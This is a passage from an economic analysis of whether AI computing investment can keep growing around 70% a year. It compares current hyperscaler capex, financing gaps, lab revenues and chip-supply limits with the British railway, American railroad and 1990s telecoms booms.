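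Because Lee and Greenbaum started from analysts' estimates, the slower growth in their figures doesn't independently confirm the consensus. They describe the exercise as a way to test assumptions, and find that the working life of chips affects the total most. Companies usually expect chips to last four to six years. If a new generation makes old chips uneconomic sooner, owners have to spend more just to keep the capacity they have.

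### How much the forecasts count against the trend

Forecasts for the coming year have repeatedly moved up towards the trend. In January 2026, Moody's expected its six companies to spend $600 billion in 2027, according to Capacity (2026). By May it expected nearly $1 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year*, and by November it expected more than that. Also in January, Moody's expected at least $3 trillion of data-centre investment over five years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says* (2026). Its latest figures for the six companies total $1.8 trillion for the first two of those years.

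The consensus forecast for hyperscaler capex in 2027 has also risen, from $920 billion in June to about $1.1 trillion. The June figure, which the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *估雲端巨擘2027資本支出上看1.4兆美元 高盛批華爾街同業太保守*, implied growth of just 22% in 2027. Ryan Hammond of Goldman Sachs thought this too low. He reasoned that capex would reach about $1.1 trillion that year if AI investment rose to 2–3% of GDP, as investment in railways and cars once did.

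The forecast of a plateau in 2028 may prove too cautious for the same reason. It is also partly an assumption, since S&P Global Ratings says its models "generally assume" a turning point in 2028, after which revenue grows faster and capex growth slows. Goldman Sachs also gives physical reasons, including shortages of electricity, labour and memory chips, but these would delay spending more than they would reduce demand.

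Still, for the 70% path to hold, the consensus forecast for 2030 would have to be too low by a factor of more than five. JPMorgan expects the industry to build 151 gigawatts from 2027 to 2031, while Dylan Patel expects it to build that much by the spring of 2029. They disagree mainly about how much will be built, since JPMorgan's cost of about $46 billion per gigawatt is close to the Patels' figure for equipment alone.

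If JPMorgan is right, computing power will keep growing, but much more slowly. If spending is flat and chips last about five years, new purchases will eventually only replace worn-out chips, and all further growth will come from better chips. Epoch AI has measured a 30% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. At that rate, the computing power bought each year would rise almost fourfold in five years with flat spending, and more than fiftyfold if spending also grew by 70% a year.

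## What happened to earlier investment booms and to forecasts of them?

Forecasts of a slowdown in AI spending have a poor record so far. Barron's examined more than a decade of analysts' forecasts for the five hyperscalers, in an article that Mint (2026) republished. Over the past decade, analysts raised their first estimate of a year's capex by 33% on average. For the 2027 fiscal year, they have already raised it by 183%. Their estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, and their estimate for Microsoft rose the least, by 78%. The 2027 figures compare earlier forecasts with later ones, since the companies have yet to spend most of the money.

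Forecasts of worldwide data-centre capex have also been far too low. Dell'Oro Group's *Worldwide Data Center Capex to Grow at a 24 Percent CAGR* (2024) forecast growth of 24% a year. In February 2025, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025) forecast that spending would pass $1 trillion by 2029. Spending grew by 57% in 2025, to $726 billion. By April 2026, Dell'Oro expected it to pass $1 trillion that year, three years earlier than it had forecast, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026).

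Dell'Oro Group also raised its forecast for 2030, from $1.7 trillion early in 2026, as Fibre Systems reported, to more than $3 trillion by August, according to its *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*. Each time, the firm started from a higher level but still assumed that growth would soon slow. Even its latest forecast implies growth of only about 30% a year after 2026. Memory and storage became more expensive, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Global Data Center Capex Projection Passes $1 Trillion*, so part of the error was in prices rather than in the amount of computing power that companies would buy.

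### How simple extrapolation has done

Analysts' mistakes don't prove that extrapolation works better. One way to check is to assume that hyperscaler capex grows each year at the same rate as the year before and compare the result with Vanguard's totals.

| Year | Extrapolated from the previous year's growth | Vanguard's total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $177 billion | $159 billion | 11% too high |
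| 2023 | $193 billion | $154 billion | 25% too high |
| 2024 | $149 billion | $241 billion | 38% too low |
| 2025 | $377 billion | $416 billion | 9% too low |
| 2026 | $718 billion | $777 billion (estimate) | 8% too low |

This method did well in 2025 and 2026, but it missed both the dip of 2023 and the start of the boom in 2024, because extrapolation fails when a trend changes. Forecasts of a slowdown are wrong every year until the slowdown comes, so a run of failed warnings is weak evidence about how long a boom will last.

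### British railways in the 1840s

Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of investment manias, gives yearly figures for the British railway boom in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). He took most of them from modern economic historians.

| Year | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Railway revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | £2,328 |
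| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £1,833 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | £1,890 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £1,918 |

British railway investment more than doubled in both 1845 and 1846, growing faster than AI spending has, and at its peak made up half of all British investment. Extending that growth to 1850 would have given a forecast of about £1.1 billion, twice Britain's GDP. Actual railway investment that year was £13.1 million.

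The boom ended because the railways earned too little. Investors expected dividends of 10%, which would have required revenue of £30–60 million a year by about 1850. Revenue was £6 million in 1845 and only £14.4 million in 1851. Odlyzko (2012) explains in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* that lines also cost more than expected to build and run. Odlyzko (2024) reports in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* that ordinary shares paid an average of 1.83% in 1850, well below the return on government bonds.

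Railway investment kept rising for two years after railway shares peaked in mid-1845. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 4,538 miles in 1846 but only 1,354 in 1847, when companies spent the most. By then the companies had sunk so much money into unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them.

A boom can also end when the investment succeeds. Britain had an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, and its investors eventually earned more than government bonds paid. Yearly investment still fell by more than half, from £11.0 million in 1839 to £4.8 million in 1843. Odlyzko argues that the investors' success made the next boom worse, because people concluded that the first had stopped too early and took later warnings less seriously. People who dismiss warnings about AI spending because earlier warnings were wrong are reasoning in much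 the same way.

The railways remained useful after the crash, and the network grew from about 6,600 miles in 1850 to 10,400 in 1860. Britain also entered a quarter-century of fast growth around 1850, though people have argued since the 1850s about how much of it the railways caused. Even then, GDP rose by only 43% over the 1850s, before adjusting for an 18% rise in consumer prices.

### American railroads

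The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Spending on it peaked at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, according to *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026). Liaquat Ahamed, a former investment manager who writes popular financial history, explicitly uses the episode to warn about AI.

In this boom, credit ran out. Railroad companies raised more than three-quarters of their money by selling bonds, many of them to Europeans, and war between France and Prussia disrupted European markets in 1870. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a second transcontinental line, but he raised only $14 million and began lending the railroad his depositors' money. His bank failed in September 1873. Within two years, a third of all American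 railroad bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had almost stopped. Ahamed estimates that the crash set the network back by about five years, after which there were two smaller booms.

Economic historians disagree widely about how much the railroads added to output. Robert Fogel asked what it would have cost to move the same goods by water and wagon, and his method implies that American productivity would have been about 3% lower without railroads. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) finds a much larger effect by comparing how manufacturing changed in counties that gained better access to markets. It puts the lost productivity at 25% in 1880 and 28% in 1890, according to Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*.

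The difference comes mainly from gains at firms that used the railroads. Many manufacturers had been using less labour, material and equipment than was efficient, so when railroads brought them more customers and they expanded, the value of their output rose by more than the cost of the extra inputs. Fogel's method leaves out this gain. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, part of the larger estimate also reflects population growth, since the calculation assumes that the country would have had fewer people without railroads. The railroad companies captured only 8% of the return that society received on their capital, according to the same summary.

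If American output in 1890 would have been 28% lower without railroads, railroads had raised it by 39%. Spread over the six decades after the first lines opened, that gain adds a little over half a percentage point to growth each year. Doubling world GDP by 2033 requires a gain of 100% in seven years. AI may prove far more productive than railroads, but no railroad boom raised output that fast.

### Telecoms in the 1990s

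New technology and deregulation set off a telecoms boom in 1997 that turned to bust in 2000, according to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003). *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) estimates that American companies invested about $150 billion over the whole boom, or 1.5% of one year's GDP. Yearly investment therefore peaked at a much smaller share of the economy than in either railway boom.

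This boom rested on an extrapolation of growth in internet traffic. Executives at WorldCom, a large telecoms company, claimed that traffic doubled every 100 days and had grown a millionfold from 1993 to 1999. In a May 2000 talk on "the dangers of linear thinking in an exponential world", one of them predicted that it would grow by a factor of between one million and ten million over the next five years.

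The executives were right that traffic was growing exponentially, but they had the rate badly wrong. An industry representative later told the Richmond Fed that traffic was growing about 100% a year, which multiplies it by 32 in five years. Applying a leading AI lab's threefold growth to the whole industry risks the same mistake.

Too many companies had built networks for too few customers. They cut prices to win business, their profits fell, and investors stopped supplying money. Network companies cut their capital investment by half, according to Noam (2006). The American industry shed a quarter of its employees between March 2001 and the end of 2005, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2006).

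Historians differ on what the country got for the money. Odlyzko considers about $100 billion of long-distance fibre a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. John Turner, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, told Barron's that both the railway and dot-com booms were "useful" bubbles, because they gave society important infrastructure quickly even where investors lost money.

### Does it help to know the cause?

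Critics of AI forecasts object that a growth rate only describes the past. To expect growth to continue, one needs to know what has caused it and why that cause will persist. Without knowing that, even a curve that fits three years of data perfectly is little help in predicting the next seven, because many different processes look the same in their early years.

Defenders of the trend can reply that they know its cause. More compute has produced more capable models, customers pay for those models, and the revenue justifies buying more compute. People can check each link every year. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Barron's that the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue already shows that people will pay for AI services.

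Some exponential trends have also lasted for decades. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cites fifty years of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But unlike exponential growth in spending, that doubling could continue without taking an ever larger share of the world's income.

British railway promoters had a causal model of demand that worked at first but later led them to overestimate revenue. Specialists called traffic takers counted the coach passengers on a route and assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. In the 1830s, their revenue forecasts proved remarkably accurate. In the 1840s, they applied similar reasoning to thousands of miles of competing lines and counted many of the same passengers several times. Their revenue estimates added up to at least £24 million a year.

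Odlyzko shows how someone could have checked that total. Tax records implied that all the coaches in England and Wales carried passengers about 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that distance and charging two pence a mile gives a little under £6 million, and freight would have added about £3 million. The traffic takers' own method therefore supported no more than about £9 million for the whole country. (Actual revenue in 1851 was higher, at £14.4 million, because the method ignored the steady growth of travel. A careful sceptic would also have been wrong, though by less.)

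The causal explanation for AI's growth could fail in a similar way. It could hold at today's spending of $0.8 trillion a year but not at the $33 trillion that 70% annual growth would reach in 2033. Checking it every year would help but may not give much warning. British railway revenue per mile, for example, barely changed in 1846 and then fell by 14% in 1847, the year investment peaked.

### One or two years, or seven?

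The record of past booms suggests that AI computing spending is more likely to stay on trend for the next year or two than to halt immediately, because large projects take years to finish and companies have already committed to many of them. Amazon and Google also have a reason to keep building, since each reported about $240 billion of contracted future revenue in February 2026, according to Network World. But extrapolating even one year ahead can be badly wrong. If someone had assumed that British railway investment would grow as fast in 1848 as it had in 1847, their forecast would have been nearly twice the actual figure. The collapse in new railway approvals would have been a better guide, and the closest equivalents today are companies' spending plans and newly signed contracts.

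The evidence that AI spending can keep growing at this pace for seven more years is much weaker. British railway investment grew rapidly for three years, and the telecoms boom lasted about as long. The American railroad boom lasted about seven years, but the network grew by only 10% a year. AI spending has grown by about 70% a year since 2023 and would have to keep up that pace for ten years in total to stay on trend until 2033.

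These booms are famous partly because they ended badly, and investment in other technologies may have slowed more gently. But even a gentle slowdown would put AI spending far below the trend. If annual growth fell from 70% to 30% after 2028, spending in 2033 would be about $8.7 trillion instead of $33 trillion.

The railway peaks also suggest how long the trend could continue before it exceeded historical precedent. Hyperscaler capex in 2026 equals about 2.4% of American GDP. At 70% annual growth, it would pass the American railway peak as a share of GDP in 2028 and the British one in 2029. This comparison overstates the burden on the United States because some of the data centres are abroad. Measured against world GDP, AI spending would approach the British peak in 2031.

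A temporary interruption would matter too, because the claim is that world GDP will double by the early 2030s. American railroads did expand over the two decades after 1872, but a forecast that year of continued expansion would have been wrong for the first five years. If AI spending stalled for five years from 2028, growth would not resume until 2033.

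## Who could pay for several trillion dollars a year?

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of what their existing businesses earned. The five companies' capex was a little over a third of their operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before it invests anything) from 2018 to 2021 and 45% from 2022 to 2025, according to ICICI Bank Research's figures in NDTV Profit. What remains after capex is free cash flow, which a company can keep, pay to shareholders or use to repay debt. By the autumn of 2026, the five companies had no free cash flow left.

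### The end of spare cash

Epoch AI predicted this by extrapolating two trends. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the five companies' operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and their cash capex by about 70%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter gives dates from the second to the fourth quarter.

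The five companies' capex overtook their operating cash flow on schedule. In the third quarter, they spent $230 billion and generated $199 billion, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. A cryptocurrency exchange's research arm is a weak source for this, but Reuters also found a deficit over a longer period. From January to September, the companies' operating cash flow was $542.9 billion and their capex $556.9 billion, the first such deficit since 2011, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

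Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta sooner than Epoch AI's trends implied. Those trends put the change in early 2027 for Alphabet, the third quarter of 2027 for Meta and 2028 for Microsoft. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta, −$33.5 billion at Amazon and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft. Alphabet's deficit was partly temporary, because it had paid a $5.2 billion European fine and was building up a stock of its own chips to sell.

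All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its comparison. They pay for a chip at once, but their accounts spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. They also freed some cash by cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet and Meta, which had spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025, stopped them altogether, so they have none left to cut.

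The table below extends both of Epoch AI's trends, in trillions of dollars. It starts from capex of $0.8 trillion in 2026 and cash flow of about $0.75 trillion, slightly above the pace of the first nine months.

| Year | Operating cash flow, +23% a year | Capex, +70% a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 0.44 |
| 2028 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 1.18 |
| 2029 | 1.40 | 3.93 | 2.53 |
| 2030 | 1.72 | 6.68 | 4.96 |

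Over the four years, cash flow would cover a little over a third of the spending, leaving the companies to find $9.1 trillion elsewhere. If cash flow grew by 29% a year, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, they would still need $8.4 trillion from other sources.

S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow to recover by 2029, 王 reports. But that forecast relies on S&P's assumption that capex growth will slow from 2028.

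### Borrowing, and who else pays for it

Moody's believes that most of the five hyperscalers can take on more debt. It counted about $770 billion of debt at the five companies in mid-2026, Key4biz reports. It also counted $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly fall outside that figure, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not yet begun. Some of these commitments will become capex later, so adding them to spending forecasts would count some money twice. In the year to June, the five companies and CoreWeave generated $644 billion after paying dividends, well short of their expected capex for 2026.

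SemiAnalysis expects the whole industry to spend $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029. The firm's Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel he thought cash could cover about $6 trillion of that and companies would have to borrow at least $5 trillion. This is one analyst's estimate, but it is close to the $4.2 trillion total of the gaps in the table for 2027 to 2029.

American companies with investment-grade ratings, which mark them as safe borrowers, together issued $1.7 trillion of bonds in the first seven months of 2026, according to ICICI, or about $2.9 trillion a year at that pace. On the 70% path, five companies would need $2.5 trillion in 2029 and $5 trillion in 2030. Banks and private funds could lend some of it, and Moody's expects them to carry more of the risk.

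Borrowing on this scale would raise interest rates for everyone else, which economists call crowding out. At any time, people and companies save only so much. If AI companies want a much larger share of those savings, they have to offer lenders a higher rate, and every other borrower then has to match it. Some of those borrowers give up. A family doesn't buy a house, or a manufacturer puts off a new factory. (Rates would also rise if savers simply came to expect faster growth.)

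Meta recently borrowed at 5–6%, according to Dylan Patel, who guessed that it would be willing to pay 8% and that the extra 2.5 percentage points would spread to other borrowers. He admitted that he had no model behind those numbers. If interest rates rose from 6% to 8.5%, the yearly payment on a 30-year mortgage would rise by roughly 28%, but the payment on a chip paid off over five years would rise by only about 7%, because most of it covers the price of the chip. Higher rates would therefore slow the building of houses, power stations and other long-lived projects well before they stopped companies from buying chips.

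Governments would have to pay more interest too. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would, over five years, increase the share of American tax revenue spent on interest from 20% to 25%. He expected the United States to cope by taxing data centres, but feared defaults in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria, which have a lot of debt, little tax revenue and frequent repayments. These effects would make it harder for world GDP to double, since the rest of the economy has to grow as well.

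ICICI argues that crowding out has already begun. It estimates AI debt at about $500 billion in 2026, more than the $424 billion of 20- to 30-year bonds that the US Treasury issued in 2025, net of repayments. This comparison is misleading because the $500 billion is close to ICICI's estimate for AI debt of all maturities, and ICICI classes only 23% of the hyperscalers' bonds as "very long term". If the same share applies to all AI debt, about $115 billion competes directly with the Treasury's longest bonds. ICICI expects the pressure to ease after 2027, but on the 70% path, borrowing would keep growing.

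Lenders may limit the build-out before then. Two Moody's analysts, Charleyne Biondi and Vincent Gusdorf, warned that if cash flow keeps lagging behind investment, higher borrowing costs could eventually restrain spending, especially at weaker companies.

### Selling shares

Companies must repay lenders by a set date but not shareholders, so selling shares suits an investment whose revenue may come late. Shareholders have also invested large sums recently. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO). It sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

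These two record offerings together would pay for about two months of the hyperscalers' spending. Anthropic could sell more shares, since those in the IPO made up only about 5.8% of the company and their price rose by a third on the first day, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). But some of this money comes from Anthropic's suppliers and returns to them as payment. Several of these suppliers, which include Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, are or will be its shareholders, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Their investments in Anthropic come from the same budgets that are already short of cash.

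Share sales also depend on investor confidence. Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% after its October results, their largest one-day fall ever. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's shares also fell, after results that looked strong at first glance. Companies can raise the most when investors already believe in the boom, and much less if revenue disappoints and they need the money to survive.

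### The revenue that a trillion dollars requires

Lenders and shareholders both expect a return, so customers eventually have to pay for everything. The amount depends on how long the equipment lasts, what it costs to run and what return investors want. If an asset costs *K* and lasts *n* years, then to repay its cost with a yearly return *r* it has to earn

*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

each year. Suppose that three-quarters of a trillion dollars goes on chips, servers and networks that last five years, that the rest goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20, and that investors want 10%.

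| | Cost | Needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $750 billion | $198 billion |
| Buildings and power equipment | $250 billion | $29 billion |
| Electricity, staff and repairs | | $25 billion |
| Total | $1 trillion | $252 billion |

The running costs are also an assumption. The money buys about 17 gigawatts of equipment at $45 billion per gigawatt, the middle of Dylan Patel's range. Electricity would cost roughly $12 billion a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, and the table includes about the same amount for staff and repairs. Including the equipment, the total comes to $15 million a year per megawatt. Patel puts the usual rent for computing power at $10–15 million, so the assumed costs are realistic or slightly high.

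The life of the chips matters most. If they last only three years, the owner needs $356 billion a year. Raising the return to 15% instead brings the figure to $289 billion.

An AI company that rents this capacity has to charge its customers more than the rent, because it also pays staff and sales partners. If the rent is two-thirds of its revenue, customers have to pay about $380 billion a year to support just one year of capex. If companies spend a trillion dollars every year, customers will have to pay about $1.9 trillion a year once five years' worth of equipment is running.

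On the 70% path, capex from 2026 to 2030 would total $15 trillion and require $5.7 trillion a year from customers, more than a tenth of what the world's workers earn. The revenue needed from AI alone would be somewhat lower, since some of the capex has other uses.

So far, revenue has kept up with spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division grew by 39%, Microsoft's Azure by 48% and Google Cloud by 103%, according to 王. Together they took in $39 billion more than a year earlier, an increase of $157 billion at a yearly rate. On the assumptions above, the $416 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2025 needed about $105 billion a year in revenue. But the spending of 2026 will need almost $200 billion a year on top of that, and the spending of 2027, if it stays on trend, will need a further $340 billion or more a year. Some of the cloud revenue also comes from AI labs, which pay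 part of it with investors' money.

### What the labs earn

OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI directly, so their revenue is a better test of what customers will pay. The usual measure is the run rate, a recent month's revenue scaled up to a full year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (all unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
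| Latest run rate | $81 billion, end of October | About $50 billion, end of November |
| Recent change in run rate | Up $10 billion in a month | None in two months |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

Anthropic reported its own revenue and run rate, the latter in its IPO filing. OpenAI publishes no accounts. An unnamed person gave Bloomberg its quarterly revenue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and the loss comes from a similar report in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI's run rate comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which adds that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. The two companies count revenue differently, so their combined run rate of about $131 billion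 is a rough total.

The two labs' revenue would have to grow 2.6-fold a year to reach $5.7 trillion about four years from now. Both have recently grown faster than that. Anthropic's revenue has grown 47% a quarter, an annual rate of 4.7-fold, and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times what it had been a year earlier. Other sellers would also earn part of the total.

This growth will be hard to sustain. Anthropic's quarterly growth was more than 140% in the second quarter but then fell to 47%, and OpenAI's run rate appears to have stalled. If the labs' combined revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $2.1 trillion at the end of 2030, a little over a third of what the 70% path requires.

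Anthropic makes money on serving its customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of its compute went to training, research and internal use. A lab could become very profitable by cutting that research, but its models would soon be outdated.

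### Growth that arrives a year late

Early in 2026, Amodei said that buying as much compute as possible could destroy Anthropic even if he was right about the technology. He was responding to Dwarkesh Patel, who had suggested that someone who expects AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars would do so. Anthropic's revenue run rate was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year.

A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much compute it wanted for the end of 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by then, enough to pay for $1 trillion of compute a year. But the commitment would last five years and total $5 trillion. If revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. With fivefold growth, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter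 of the yearly bill. He therefore aimed to support "hundreds of billions, not trillions".

He was fairly sure that AI systems as capable as human geniuses would arrive within a few years. He was much less sure how long customers would take to start paying trillions for them, and thought it might be one year, two or possibly five. That uncertainty alone makes it risky to sign large contracts. A lab that stakes the company on its revenue forecast three years in a row, and is 80% sure of the forecast each time, has only about an even chance of surviving.

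Patel objected that a company with a data centre full of geniuses would not need to wait for customers, because it could put them to work on its own businesses or on building better AI. He added that a cautious lab would fall behind if a competitor bought a trillion dollars of compute. Amodei conceded that there was some gain, but argued that each extra dollar of research compute improves a model less than the one before, and that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

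Ordering compute cautiously also has drawbacks. If Anthropic's revenue run rate keeps growing by $10 billion a month, it will reach about $100 billion at the end of 2026, almost exactly the tenfold growth that Amodei had declined to count on. The company told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its compute, so it probably missed out on revenue. In Amodei's model of the industry, a lab that orders too little makes a good profit but has little compute left for research, while one that orders far too much goes bankrupt. Because bankruptcy is so much worse, even a lab that expects very fast growth will order less than that forecast alone would justify.

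Anthropic has since become bolder. It has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint. Its five largest contracts will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the capacity is delivered, which is more than its current run rate. But it had $131 billion on hand before its IPO, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* in the newsletter thezvi. With the money it has raised since, it could pay for those contracts for about two years without any revenue. The share sales let it survive a delay that would have ruined it at the start of the year.

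The labs' caution also limits how much other companies can build. Dylan Patel explained that most data-centre companies find a customer before they start building, then use the signed contract to borrow the money. These companies can therefore expand only as fast as customers are willing to sign. Meta and SpaceX are exceptions, since they can build on their own credit and look for buyers later.

This makes Amodei's own forecast for the industry hard to reach. His 300 gigawatts in 2029 would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year, and buyers would have to order much of that capacity in 2027 and 2028 because the lead time is one to two years. If OpenAI and Anthropic triple their revenue by the end of 2027, their combined revenue will be about $390 billion a year. To take even half of the 300 gigawatts, they would have to commit to spending four to six times that amount every year.

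## Could enough chips, data centres and electricity be supplied?

Even if buyers committed all the money, the industry would still have to make, house and power the chips. Some of the factories and machines needed take years to build, so orders placed now can do little to increase supply before 2028.

### What one gigawatt contains

Factories make many chips at once on thin discs of silicon called wafers. In March 2026, Dylan Patel said that a gigawatt of Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips due later that year, takes about 55,000 advanced 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 older 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the memory that holds a model's data while it runs. Networking, which lets thousands of chips work on one task, makes up 15–20% of a cluster's cost.

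The gigawatt refers only to the power the servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add 20–30%, and power plants need spare capacity for repairs and hot days.

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, memory and networking | $40–50 billion | Two to three years for a new chip factory |
| Building and cooling | $15–20 billion | Under a year, eight months at the fastest |
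| Power plant (1.2 gigawatts) | About $3 billion | Depends on the type |

The first row comes from Dylan Patel and the other costs from Lee and Greenbaum. Together these costs come to $58–73 billion. Lee and Greenbaum's total is about $45 billion because they assume cheaper servers. They price each processor at $80,500, including its share of the server, and assume that it draws three kilowatts, which works out at $27 billion per gigawatt. Networking explains only part of the difference between this and Patel's figure. Lee and Greenbaum put an older cloud data centre at about $10 billion per gigawatt.

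### How many gigawatts the trend would need

The table compares the yearly capacity additions that Dylan Patel estimated in conversation with Dwarkesh Patel with the capacity that could be bought on each spending path if the cost per gigawatt stayed constant. The 2030 figure extends Dylan Patel's estimates by another 20 gigawatts.

| Gigawatts added in | Dylan Patel | Spending +70% a year | Spending doubles |
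|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 50 | 51 | 60 |
| 2028 | 70 | 87 | 120 |
| 2029 | 90–100 | 147 | 240 |
| 2030 | 110–120 (extended) | 251 | 480 |

Patel's estimate for 2027 is almost exactly on the 70% path. His estimate for 2030 is less than half of what that path needs and about a quarter of what doubling needs. Amodei's 300 gigawatts in 2029 would be about three times Patel's figure for that year.

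These estimates come from one analyst at a firm that sells its data, but they are not especially cautious. When Dwarkesh Patel asked why the world would add only 80 gigawatts in 2028, Dylan Patel called that the upper bound.

### Lithography machines and their mirrors

The slowest part of the supply chain to expand is the production of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each costs $300–400 million.

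Dylan Patel calculated how much these machines limit AI chip production. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 55,000 needed for a gigawatt of chips require 1.1 million passes. The other wafers needed for that gigawatt bring the total to about two million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes roughly 590,000 passes a year. Producing one gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

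Chipmakers had 250–300 EUV machines in March, and Patel expected about 700 by the end of the decade. If all 700 made only AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts' worth a year, less than the 251 gigawatts the 70% path requires in 2030.

ASML (2026) has since announced, along with its second-quarter results, that it will expand its capacity of around 65 standard EUV machines a year by 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Patel had expected ASML to take until 2030 to reach a little over 100 a year.

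ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that even the planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

If ASML keeps making 110 machines a year after 2028, Patel's method gives a limit of about 210–220 gigawatts in 2030. If it raises output by 30% a year in 2029 and 2030, the limit rises to about 240–255 gigawatts. That would just about match the 70% path, but only if phones, laptops and ordinary servers got no advanced chips and the last machines went into use as soon as they arrived.

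The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each machine processes 75 wafers an hour. Patel said he had left out improvements in speed for simplicity. Tom's Hardware gives a rated speed of 230 for ASML's current model and 260 for one due in early 2027. At 230, a gigawatt would need only about 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could supply more than 600 gigawatts a year. Rated speeds tend to exceed what a factory achieves in daily use, and many installed machines are older and slower, so the true limit is probably between those implied by 75 and 230 wafers an hour. The supply of EUV machines alone therefore doesn't rule out the 70% path, although it would make doubling until 2030 very difficult.

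ASML in turn depends on the German company Zeiss, the only maker of the mirrors that guide the light. Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's output, according to ASML's annual report as cited in the Russian article *Zeiss расширяет производство сложнейшей оптики, без которой невозможен выпуск 2-нанометровых чипов* (2026). Some mirrors take several months to make. Zeiss then measures their surfaces to within fractions of a nanometre, in vacuum chambers that weigh more than 150 tonnes.

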